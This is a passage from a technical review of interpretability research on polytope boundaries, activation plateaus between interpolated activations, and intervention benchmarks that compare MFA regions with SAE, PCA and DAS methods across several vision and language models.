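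*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that in a network with one hidden layer, the Hamming distance equals the number of boundaries crossed by the straight line between the two points. In a deeper network, it misses repeated crossings of the same boundary, as in the cat-and-car network. Repeated crossings are more likely on longer lines, so missing them, if anything, lowers the measured density for images of different classes.

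Black and colleagues expressed each density as a percentage of the average over all pairs. In the trained network, same-class pairs had a lower average density than different-class pairs. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave t(1873.3) = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶. In an untrained network, same-class pairs did not have a lower density.

The difference in the trained network was small, as Black and colleagues say. The axis of their chart starts at 80% of the average density, which makes the difference between the two bars look larger than it is.

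A small difference can have a tiny p-value because the p-value also depends on the number of pairs. The statistic t is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The 1,873.3 is the test's degrees of freedom. If the two groups had the same size and spread, each would have about 940 pairs, and their averages would differ by about 0.7 standard deviations. A random different-class pair would then have a higher density than a random same-class pair only about two thirds of the time. With 50 pairs in each group, the same difference would give a p-value of about 0.001.

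The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the same image appears in several pairs, the p-value is too small, though a real difference still seems likely.

### Later layers and the paths between images

The difference grew in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues explain that early layers represent details that are only weakly related to the class. Two pictures of dogs may contain quite different lines and curves, so many early boundaries separate them. Later layers represent more of what the pictures share, such as fur, a dog's face and a tail. The difference probably also grew because each code covers every layer from the chosen one to the output, so starting later leaves out the early neurons that respond to lines and curves.

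In an appendix, Black and colleagues estimated how boundary density varies along a path between two images' activations, which comparing only the endpoints can't show. They moved gradually along an arc from one activation to the other, and at each step they sampled 150 random points nearby to estimate the number of boundaries per unit of distance. They show one path in an early layer, inception3a, that passes through several other predicted classes. Density was highest in the middle, where the prediction changed most often, but they call this trend relatively weak.

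They also averaged 200 such paths for each layer. In early layers, density dipped twice, with a rise about halfway. They interpret the rise as a sign that the path had left the range of typical activations, which would have little to do with class. In later layers, density fell during the interpolation and the curve flattened. The gap between same-class and different-class pairs is largest in these later layers. This suggests that boundaries are somewhat denser all along the paths between classes, rather than concentrated in the middle.

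### Scaling an activation

For the second test, Black and colleagues multiplied an activation by a number s, which changes its length but not its direction. This is the experiment in which the class changed from cougar to cheetah. They predicted that the class would tend to change where polytope boundaries were dense, because crossing many boundaries should change the network's affine map the most.

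In inception3a, polytope boundary density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original activation. It declined as the activation was scaled up, but the predicted class kept changing, so the expected match between dense boundaries and class changes held only closer to the origin. Dense boundaries seem to mark how weak an activation can become before its direction loses its meaning, but not how strong it can become.

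Black and colleagues suggest that activations with large norms can move a long way in later layers even when the map hardly changes. The predicted class can even change without the activation crossing a polytope boundary, because every class score is a linear function of s inside one polytope. Suppose the cougar score is 4 + 6s and the cheetah score is 2 + 7s. At s = 1, the cougar score is higher, at 10 to 9. The scores are equal at s = 2, and beyond that the cheetah score is higher, although no neuron has turned on or off.

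### Where the shell comes from

The peak appeared in every direction that Black and colleagues examined, including directions made of random noise, so they describe it as a shell of dense boundaries around the origin. The peak was absent in untrained networks. They suspect it is related to the concentration of a high-dimensional ball's volume near its surface. That can't be the full explanation, since an untrained network's activation space has just as many dimensions.

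The biases offer a simpler one. If a neuron in the next layer receives w·x from the original activation, it receives s(w·x) from the scaled one and crosses its boundary at s = −b/(w·x). Suppose that every neuron has a bias of −0.5 and that w·x varies across neurons like a standard normal variable. The neurons then turn on at these scales:

| Scale of the activation | Share of neurons that turn on |
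|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 13.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 9.4% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 5.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 3.6% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 2.5% |

This produces a peak in boundary density between the origin and the activation, followed by a long decline. It happens for any direction in which w·x is spread this way, even if the weights don't represent anything. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, also found that density falls with distance from the origin in a randomly initialised network, so training isn't needed to explain why boundaries are sparse at large scales.

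Without biases, scaling an activation would cross no boundaries in the next layer, which may be what happened in the untrained network. Black and colleagues used the PyTorch version of InceptionV1, which adds batch normalisation to the original. Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's average input over a batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, it uses stored averages instead of the batch's.

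Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* that the stored averages and the shifts all start at zero in standard implementations. If the untrained network used these values and had no other biases before its ReLUs, it couldn't have had a shell. The control would then show only that training changed the biases, not that training placed the shell where meaning breaks down.

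The untrained network is also a poor baseline because, as Black and colleagues report, its activations converged on the same output even for different inputs. They suspect a quirk of their version of InceptionV1, perhaps its batch normalisation, but did not investigate.

### Could distance alone explain the difference between classes?

Batch normalisation may also affect the comparison between classes. Qi and colleagues prove that, during training, it places each boundary parallel to a hyperplane through the batch's average activation, at an offset measured in units of the batch's spread. They found that networks trained with batch normalisation had more boundaries close to the data than networks trained without it.

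Suppose all the boundaries pass through the average activation at random angles, and two activations are each at distance 1 from the average. If their directions from the average are 60 degrees apart, a third of the boundaries separate them, and the distance between them is 1. If the directions are 90 degrees apart, half of the boundaries separate them, and the distance is 1.41. The share of boundaries per unit of distance rises by 6%, from 0.333 to 0.354, even though the boundaries are unrelated to class.

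Dividing by distance therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of distance. If different-class pairs in InceptionV1 are at wider angles, the angles could explain part of the small difference. The untrained network doesn't rule out this possibility, because its activations for different classes may be no further apart than those for the same class. Comparing only pairs separated by the same distance would be a better control.

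In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) avoid the problem by counting boundaries on the same line segments before and after training. They trained small ReLU networks to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements. Each segment connects the measurements of two tumours held out from training, and they located every crossing exactly, including repeated crossings of the same neuron's boundary.

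Before training, a network with two layers of 64 neurons had an average of 46 crossings between two malignant tumours and 71 between tumours of different classes. That difference comes only from the positions of the tumours, which shows how misleading a raw count can be. A formula for random networks predicted both averages to within one crossing. Training then changed the counts in opposite directions:

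| Segment | Change in crossings after training |
|---|---|
| Between two malignant tumours | −24.1% |
| Between two benign tumours | −22.5% |
| Between a malignant and a benign tumour | +18.6% |
| Between two random points | −4.3% |

The first three changes had the same sign in all 50 combinations of network and data split. In a three-layer network, the effect grew with depth, as it did in InceptionV1. In the first layer, crossings between malignant tumours fell by 8% and crossings between classes rose by 8%. In the third layer, they fell by 49% and rose by 31%, respectively.

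This is better evidence that training moves boundaries according to class than the InceptionV1 comparison is. However, it comes from one small dataset with two classes, and the segments lie in the input space, where each axis is a measurement. The result may therefore not hold in the hidden layers of a large classifier.

### Boundaries near the decision boundary

A decision boundary is the surface on which a classifier switches from one answer to another. Polytope boundaries often lie close to it, though the two are distinct. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for computing both exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The paper applied it to a network trained to output a point's distance from the surface of a model rabbit, with opposite signs inside and outside. Many neurons in the deeper layers had boundaries close to the learned surface,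 although only the output neuron defines it.

The density of boundaries also depends heavily on the type of network. On the same slice through images of handwritten digits, a fully connected network had 318 regions, while a convolutional one with slightly fewer parameters had 8,814. A density therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same network.

The 2024 study by Humayun and colleagues tracked the boundaries during training. In most of their networks, boundaries first accumulated around the data. Much later, often long after the network had fitted its training examples, they moved from the data towards the decision boundary. In one digit classifier, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions late in training, while two squares of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

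This contrast is much larger than the one in InceptionV1, and batch normalisation may be part of the reason. It weakened the migration in a small convolutional network. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, the photograph dataset also standard for InceptionV1, density around the test images kept rising with no sign of migration. The measurements also differ, since squares beside the decision boundary cover only the densest area, while a line between two images covers everything between them.

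### What density measures besides class

Patel and Montúfar (2024) offer a partial explanation for the migration in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They define the density of boundaries around the data, averaged over small random changes to the biases, and prove that it limits how steeply the network's output can change there on average. Few boundaries near the data therefore imply a fairly flat function. In their digit classifier, density and steepness both fell late in training, while the network became harder to fool with deliberately altered images. They caution that the limit also depends on how sensitive the later layers are, which changes during training, so density and steepness don't always move together.

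This suggests another explanation for the difference between classes. A classifier's output must change between classes, and extra boundaries help it change sharply. Boundary density might therefore depend mainly on the output the network was trained to produce, and little on other meanings the network represents. For example, a cougar and a cheetah share most of their features but belong to different classes, while two pictures of the same breed of dog can differ in pose, lighting and background.

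One could test this by grouping images by a property that the classifier represents but isn't trained to predict, such as viewpoint. If pairs matched for distance and class also have a higher boundary density between viewpoints than within them, the boundaries would reflect more than the training labels.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show where one meaning ends and another begins. If a different-class pair has a higher boundary density than a same-class pair only two thirds of the time, density is a poor guide to whether two particular activations share a class. An average difference also can't show that a dense area separates two regions that each have a single meaning, because boundaries can be dense within a class for other reasons, such as the shell.

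Neither of the InceptionV1 tests directly involved polysemantic neurons. A more relevant experiment would use images that activate neuron 233 equally strongly, some because of dog noses and others because of metal poles. It would then compare the density of polytope boundaries between a nose image and a pole image with the density between two nose images or two pole images the same distance apart. A higher density between nose and pole images would be evidence that the boundaries help separate the neuron's meanings.

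## Interpolating between activations to find where the output changes

Polytope boundaries mark every change in a network's computation, including thousands that hardly affect its output. A more direct way to look for regions is to move an activation gradually and record where the output changes quickly. This also works in transformers, which don't have exact polytopes.

The basic experiment uses two prompts that differ only in their last token. One pair begins "The house at the end of the street was" and ends with either "very" or "in". The researcher records the residual stream at the last token after the model's first layer, which gives an activation A for one prompt and B for the other. The blend A + α(B − A) equals A when α is 0 and B when α is 1. The researcher then runs the prompt for A again, puts a blend in place of A, and lets the remaining layers process it. If F(X) is the residual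 stream after the last layer with X in place of A, the output has changed by

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

When the output changes at a constant rate, d(α) is a straight line. Often, though, d(α) barely rises near A, climbs steeply over a short stretch, and levels off near B. The level parts are plateaus, and the steep part is the boundary between two stable regions.

Every neuron in the blended layer changes at a constant rate along this path, and a polysemantic neuron that has the same value in A and B doesn't change at all. If the output jumps anyway, other neurons must determine which prediction the model makes.

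### Plateaus in GPT-2

This line of work began with Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (2024). They expected to find plateaus, regions where small changes to an activation have little effect on the output, because a network that computes with features in superposition has to keep removing interference to stop errors from building up from layer to layer.

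In one experiment, researchers ran ten-token snippets of web text through GPT-2 Small, took the activations after the first layer, and rotated them in random directions. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This plateau did not appear when they started from random vectors instead of real activations.

They measured the change mainly by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its curve starts out flat even if the output is changing steadily. The contrast with random vectors is therefore better evidence than the flatness. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) instead used the distance between final-layer activations, which doesn't have this problem. Real activations still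 had flatter surroundings than random vectors with the same mean and covariance.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that predictions changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than when they moved it in a random direction. In a later note, Heimersheim expressed less confidence in this result because Lee and Heimersheim (2024) had found, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, that the choice of random directions could explain much of the difference. Heimersheim did not withdraw the finding about plateaus in that note.

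It is unclear whether plateaus are evidence of superposition. One commenter argued that similar results should appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions, with or without superposition. Heimersheim replied that explaining the results still required some kind of error correction, but accepted that it didn't have to be the kind that superposition requires.

### Sharper jumps with size and training

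Janiak and colleagues replaced random disturbances with blends of two real activations. They tested 50 values of α in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They began with three pairs of prompts they considered dissimilar, such as the one about the house, and three they considered similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". In Qwen2-0.5B, the dissimilar pairs produced two plateaus with a jump between them, while the similar pairs produced nearly straight lines.

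For the dissimilar pairs, Janiak and colleagues also tracked the difference between the model's scores for the two competing next words, and it jumped in much the same way. They measured both the scores and the distance d before the final softmax, so the softmax can't be responsible for the jumps. This matters because a softmax can create plateaus on its own. If the difference in scores falls steadily from 6 to −6, the probability of one word against the other stays above 95% for the first quarter of the path and below 5% for the last quarter.

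They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models of both families. It was close to a straight line in models with random weights and became steeper during training. The steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

A steeper median could mean that individual boundaries become narrower, or that more pairs have a boundary between them. To look at the boundaries directly, Janiak and colleagues mapped the plane through three real activations in OLMo-7B. They assigned red, green and blue to the three activations, then coloured each point in the plane according to how closely the model's output there resembled its output at each of the three. With random weights, the colours blended smoothly. As training continued, they separated into solid areas with increasingly sharp borders. Individual boundaries therefore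 become narrower, at least in that plane, though the number of regions may grow as well.

### What a straight curve can hide

Janiak and colleagues interpret a straight curve between similar prompts as a sign that both lie in the same stable region. But they divide each curve by d(1), the total change between A and B, so every curve ends at 1 no matter how much the output changed. For example, suppose three pairs of prompts have these distances:

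| Pair | d(0.25) | d(0.5) | d(0.75) | d(1) | Curve after dividing by d(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different regions | 3 | 50 | 97 | 100 | Two plateaus and a jump |
| Same region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Straight line |
| No stable regions | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | Straight line |

The last two pairs have identical curves after the division, although the output changes 25 times as much in one as in the other. Janiak and colleagues interpret straight curves between similar prompts in a trained model as a sign that the prompts share a region, but in models with random weights they interpret them as a sign that there are no stable regions. Both interpretations may be right, but telling the two cases apart requires the undivided distances. In GPT-2 Small, Giglemiani and colleagues describe the plateau itself as a straight, gently rising section of the curve, which is how a short path inside one region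 should look.

The difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, the regions divide more finely as models improve, and two prompts that a person would group together may fall in different regions.

Janiak and colleagues also use the 1,000 book passages to support a link between regions and meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs whose divided curve never had a slope above 1.2 consistently had the same last token, while pairs with a slope above 10 had different ones. However, one of the low-slope pairs is "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little except the word "the". After only one layer, the residual stream at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token there, so A and B would be close together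 whatever the passages were about. Most random passages end in different tokens, so we would expect the pairs with steep curves to do so too. The result shows that the same word tends to stay within one region, which is a much weaker claim than that regions are linked to meaning.

### How MLPs build the plateaus

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) investigated which parts of a model produce the jump. They compared example pairs of prompts with and without plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They recorded the residual stream after each layer and found that the plateaus formed gradually, as every layer flattened them a little more and sharpened the boundary. Blending at a later layer gave a gentler curve because fewer layers remained to sharpen it. With the number of remaining layers held fixed, early layers sharpened the boundary more than late ones.

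Small effects can compound into a sharp jump over so many layers. If each of 35 layers stretched the distance across the boundary by 7% relative to the distance between the two endpoints, the total stretch would be about 11-fold.

To separate the contributions of attention and MLPs, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one or the other. At every layer, they replaced the frozen component's output with its average over all the blends, so that it no longer varied along the path. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely.

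The MLP result alone is not very surprising, because freezing the MLPs removes most of the nonlinear processing of the blended token. The plateaus remained when attention did not vary, which is more informative because the softmax in attention could also produce plateaus. A token's attention weight stops changing once its score is far above or below the others.

They also tested a version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the operation that rescales the residual stream before each block. Its curves were almost the same. Plateaus can therefore exist without LayerNorm, though it may have helped form them, since the model was originally trained with it.

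Finally, they measured how strongly each MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. This sensitivity was low on the plateaus and peaked at the jump. Two ReLU neurons are enough to create the same pattern in one dimension:

y = 10·ReLU(x − 0.45) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.55)

The output is 0 until x reaches 0.45, rises to 1 at x = 0.55, and stays there. One neuron starts the rise, and above 0.55 both neurons are on and their changes cancel. A real MLP spreads this work over many neurons and layers, but the example shows that the output can plateau while neurons are still responding.

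### Polytopes and stable regions

Janiak and colleagues have good evidence that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. They typically counted hundreds or thousands of sign changes between two prompts in just one layer, the last MLP of Qwen2-0.5B, which has 4,864 gates (the parts that control how much of a signal passes through), so the path probably crosses many more polytope boundaries in total.

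They also write that polytopes do not correspond to semantic differences, but their experiments don't test this. They compared the gates only at the two ends of the path, so we can't tell from the count whether the gates changed state within the plateaus or all at once during the jump.

Shinkle and Heimersheim computed the boundary density between successive steps along the path in each layer of GPT-2 Large. They counted an MLP neuron as on if its output was positive, and measured distance at the MLP's input. In most layers, the density rose moderately at the jump. It didn't rise elsewhere on the path or on paths between prompts that had no plateaus.

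The density of boundaries along the path depends heavily on which layer we use to measure distance. Suppose the path has ten equal steps in the blended layer. By a later layer, the activation moves 1 unit in each of nine steps and 10 units in the step that contains the jump. If that layer has 20 boundaries per unit on the plateaus and 30 per unit at the jump, the activation crosses 20 boundaries in an ordinary step and 300 in the jump. The boundaries are then 1.5 times as dense at the jump if we measure distance in the later layer, and 15 times as dense if we measure it in the blended layer.

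Black and colleagues defined boundary density in the space of the activation being compared, using codes that cover the later layers. By that definition, density in GPT-2 Large should peak strongly at the jump, but mostly because an activation that moves further crosses more boundaries. A moderate rise remains after correcting for distance. Only this remaining rise suggests that boundaries gather where predictions change, and it comes from a few example pairs.

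The two accounts are therefore compatible. Most crossings change little, but the output's rate of change in a ReLU network can only vary when a neuron switches, so polytope boundaries must also produce the jumps. The effect of a crossing depends on which neurons switch and how large their weights are. In the two-neuron example, adding a thousand other neurons with tiny weights would add a thousand boundaries anywhere on the path without moving the jump.

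Boundaries can also be sparse around real activations for reasons unrelated to meaning. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) counted the neuron boundaries that cut through a small neighbourhood of each input in Pythia language models. The count fell during training, while the models became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the token embeddings. This is partly because a few neurons have values orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which pushes the whole activation away from the boundaries. Setting the six largest values to zero in Pythia-160M raised the count from 2,483 to 3,256, while zeroing six random ones raised it only to 2,518.

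These huge values are usually similar for every input, so they would push activations away from boundaries whatever the text is about. Fahradyan and colleagues also found that Pythia-160M kept only 6.6% of its predictions when they chose the changes to its embeddings to do the most damage. A plateau that extends far in random directions can evidently be very narrow in others.

### Newer models, and directions with a meaning

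Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, possibly because they measured the effect after the last layer. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured it at the second-to-last layer, because the last one behaves atypically, and rotated activations instead of blending them. They found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Nobody seems to have compared the two measurements on the same Gemma model, so it remains a guess that the method explains the difference.

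Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether the edge of a plateau depends on meaning. They computed directions for 33 concepts, such as gender, wealth, French and Python, by subtracting average activations for contrasting prompts. They then rotated activations from unrelated text towards one concept, towards another, or towards a mixture of the two, and noted the angle at which the output had changed by a set amount. If φ sets the proportions of the mixture, α is the angle for the mixture, and α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the separate concepts, their results fit the curve

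(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the edge of the plateau is an ellipse, and the model responds to the two concepts no differently from mixtures of them. With a larger p, the edge bulges outwards between the concepts, so the activation has to move further in a mixed direction to have the same effect.

For pairs of concepts in Gemma, p averaged 2.42. It was 2.28 for SAE directions, and close to 2 for random directions and for differences between unrelated prompts. Rotating the concept directions gradually towards random ones made p fall steadily towards 2.

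The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.4 and two equally sensitive concepts, an even mixture has to go only about 6% further than either concept alone, as measured by the sine of the angle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that p would be higher for the model's true features, which their directions only approximate. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4. They add that a high p isn't enough to identify a feature, because some directions they found in early searches for a high p didn't otherwise behave like features.

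*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that the jumps are specific to real activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the researchers interpolated along a circle around the origin that passes through the directions of two activations. Unlike a straight line, the circle keeps the blend at the same length throughout. They then measured how fast the output several layers later changes at each angle.

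Along the path between two real activations, the output typically changed slowly near each end and quickly in between. This region of fast change, or barrier, was usually absent between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so interpolation alone doesn't produce it. The height of the barrier distinguished 128 new real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984, depending on the model.

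The same result raises a problem for treating these regions as units of meaning. If almost any two real activations have a barrier between them, each region may contain little more than the surroundings of one activation, and it would then have a single meaning by default. Finlayson and colleagues did find broader regions in a plane they chose to separate languages, with one region each for activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles. The English region was the largest. But two English activations might share a region in that plane and still have a barrier between them in another, so the size of a region depends on the plane chosen.

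### Are the blends realistic?

A blend halfway between two real activations may not resemble anything the model produces from text, though its length is a lesser concern. In GPT-2 Small, Giglemiani and colleagues give a typical activation length of about 56 and an average distance of about 40 between the activations they compared. If both endpoints have the typical length, the halfway blend has a length of about 52, only 7% shorter. The blend's direction then changes about 15% faster in the middle of the path than at the ends, far too little to explain a sharp jump in the output. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found plateaus when they used a curved path that avoids most of this shortening.

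The combination of features is more likely to be unusual. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from SAE directions, matching how often each direction is normally active and the angles between them. These still had less pronounced plateaus than real activations. Finlayson and colleagues injected artificial activations into Llama and found that the layer-to-layer changes in their length gradually became more like those of real activations. They interpret this as error correction that moves unusual activations towards familiar regions.

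If they are right, a jump marks where later layers start to correct a blend towards B instead of A. This is a real property of the network, but ordinary text might never produce an activation near that boundary. The boundary's location would then matter more for editing activations than for interpreting unedited ones.

The output can also jump on the straight path between two activations but not on another path between them. With the ring of weekdays, for example, the prediction jumped only on the straight path through the middle, away from the real activations. Before claiming that two meanings occupy separate regions, a researcher should also look for real activations between them and try a path through those.

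Some blends have a sensible interpretation. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the input embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and put the result into various prompts. When they asked Llama 3 whether the blend was red, its answer shifted smoothly from yes to no as the blend moved from apples to bananas. When they asked for the blend's most common colour, the answer was green near the middle but not at either end. Gemma 1 and Mistral gave the same results.

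### The same next word or the same meaning

The answers about apples and bananas also depended on the question. When asked whether the blend was a fruit, Llama 3 answered yes at every point on the path, so the whole path lies in one stable region for that question. For the question about colour, the same path passes through at least three answers. The boundaries depend on the rest of the prompt as well as on the activation, so a map of regions drawn for one prompt may be wrong for another.

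Because F captures what the model uses to predict the next word, information that affects only later words can differ between A and B without changing F much. For example, a story might continue with "the" whether its main character is a doctor or a thief, and the difference might matter only several sentences later.

Janiak and colleagues' classifications of their examples match the model's next-word predictions more closely than the meaning of the text. They classed "she picked up the phone to call her" and the same words ending in "him" as dissimilar. The two are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him". They classed "pages of" and "pages in" as similar, although they classed "very" and "in" as dissimilar in the example about the house.

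A better test would vary meaning and prediction separately. Some pairs would be paraphrases with different likely next words, and others would be unrelated sentences with the same likely next word. If stable regions follow meaning, the paraphrases should share a region and the unrelated sentences should not. The researcher would need to report undivided distances, use the same last token in every pair, and let the model continue for several sentences to reveal delayed effects. Keeping the last token fixed would also test a case that Finlayson and colleagues leave open, that of one word in slightly different contexts. They expect the geometry to be more complicated there, with the activations perhaps lying on a continuous surface instead of in separate basins.

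## Moving activations into a region to test its effect

A region can have a good label even if later layers don't use it. To test whether they do, researchers change an activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. Most of these tests use the Gaussian regions found by MFA, because each has a centroid to move the activation towards.

### Moving to a place or shifting by an offset

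Shafran and colleagues use two interventions. The first moves an activation x part of the way to the centroid μ_k of region k:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the centroid replaces the activation completely. The second adds the region's loadings (the columns of W_k) in amounts v that the researcher chooses:

x′ = x + W_k v

Adding a region's loadings to an activation x shifts it along the directions in which the region's activations vary. In Gemma-2-2B, moving activations towards the centroid of one region made words such as "foyer" and "showroom" more likely. Adding one of that region's loadings favoured words about theatres, a second favoured words about casinos, and a third favoured words about restaurants.

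Steering with an SAE usually adds a fixed direction, x′ = x + αd. The offset intervention works the same way, except that its directions come from one region. Moving towards a centroid is different, because the shift is α(μ_k − x) and so depends on the starting point. In the cat-and-car network, suppose that the region for cat ears has its centroid at (0.8, 0.6) and that the activation is a car wheel at (0.8, −0.6):

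| Change to the car wheel | New activation | Cat unit's output | Car unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Add the cat-ear direction at full strength | (1.6, 0) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Move halfway to the cat-ear centroid | (0.8, 0) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Move 80% of the way | (0.8, 0.36) | 0.36 | 0 |

Adding the direction gives the activation for an ear and a wheel together. Moving towards the centroid gradually replaces the wheel with an ear, and the car unit is off once α exceeds about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron, neuron 1, stays at 0.8 throughout.

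Shafran and colleagues compared moving activations towards a centroid with adding the centroid to them, using 100 regions from layer 18 of Gemma and a steering score from 0 to 2. Moving scored 0.24 on average, and adding scored 0.124. For SAE directions, adding worked slightly better than moving (0.195 against 0.177). They conclude that a centroid mainly represents a position.

That is plausible, but the test put adding at a disadvantage. A centroid includes whatever all activations at that layer have in common, so adding it mostly increases that shared part. The strengths also ranged from 0.4 to 100, a range chosen for SAE directions. Unless the researchers first rescaled the centroids, most of those strengths would have overwhelmed the original activation. Subtracting the layer's average activation from each centroid before adding it would make the comparison fairer.

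### Copying one variable from another prompt

An intervention is more informative if it has to change one thing and leave others alone. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around causal variables, which are quantities in a simple algorithm that the model might be following, such as the continent of a city. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies part of an activation from the second run into the first. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives the answer the algorithm would give with only that variable changed.

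One task, RAVEL, concerns the continent, country and language of cities. Suppose the first prompt asks for the continent of Paris and the second mentions Tokyo. Copying the continent information from the second prompt's activations into the first's should change the answer from Europe to Asia. If the first prompt asks for the language of Paris instead, the same copy should leave the answer as French. The benchmark has equal numbers of these two cases, so an intervention that does nothing gets about half the answers right, as does one that changes every attribute.

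The other task, MCQA, uses multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The variable is the position of the correct answer in the list. If the correct answer is fourth in the first prompt and second in the other, copying the position from the other prompt into the first should make the model give the second letter in the first prompt's list. The two lists can use different letters, which separates the position from the letter.

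To decide what to copy, a method first rewrites the activation as a list of parts, such as SAE coefficients. With MFA, the parts are the most likely region and the activation's factor values within it. A sparse mask, trained to make as many interventions as possible succeed, then selects only a few parts to copy. DAS, a supervised method, instead learns new directions specifically for the variable.

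The table gives the percentage of successful interventions. The last column comes from Mueller and colleagues, who copied the entire activation at whichever layer worked best.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | Mask on neurons | DAS | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 56 |
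| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 68 |

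MFA beat the SAEs in all eight rows and slightly beat DAS on continents, although it learned its regions without labels. On countries, it was only 3 points better than copying the entire activation in Gemma and 10 points better in Llama. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries that used nonlinear functions improved substantially on the benchmark's earlier results, so DAS is not the upper limit.

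MFA had an advantage over the SAEs because Shafran and colleagues fitted new, small mixtures to the benchmark's own prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for the city questions, whereas the SAEs came from general text. PCA is a fairer comparison because its components also came from the benchmark's prompts, and MFA beat it in seven of the eight rows. The researchers reported MFA's scores at its best settings on the validation data, which the benchmark provides for tuning, so the scores may be a little high. Because these mixtures were new, the results don't test the labelled regions for films or emotions found with the larger mixtures.

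### Which region, or where in the region

Shafran and colleagues then tested in Gemma whether the variables depended on the region or on the offset within it. They restricted the mask to the centroids, so an intervention could change the activation's region but not its factor values. The scores for cities hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39.

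They conclude that the region carries most of the information about a city's attributes, while the answer's position depends on variation within regions. This could happen if European and Asian cities form separate clouds of activations, while questions with the same layout share a cloud and differ within it by which answer is correct.

As a second control, the researchers fitted a single factor analyser to the whole space, with as many factors as each MFA region had. This analyser has only one region, so all its information is in the factor values, yet it matched MFA on the city questions. The continent can therefore be read from either the choice of region or the position in a single global subspace. MFA's high score shows that it found the variable, but not that the network's computation depends on separate regions.

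Answer position is better evidence for regions. The single factor analyser scored 35 in both models, far below MFA's 80 in Gemma and 71 in Llama. Some of the paired questions differ only in their letters, so the correct position is the same in both and doing nothing counts as a success. If these make up a third of the pairs, doing nothing would score about 33, so centroids alone and a single subspace alone are close to useless, and MFA needs both.

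However, copying the entire activation scored 77 in Gemma, only 3 points less than MFA. Copying everything works at a layer where the model has found the position but has not yet looked up the letter, because the activation contains little else that could disturb the answer. MFA's score also depended heavily on the layer, reaching 80 at layer 17 but never exceeding 69 at any other. The region and offset together find the position, but they isolate it only slightly better than copying the entire activation does.

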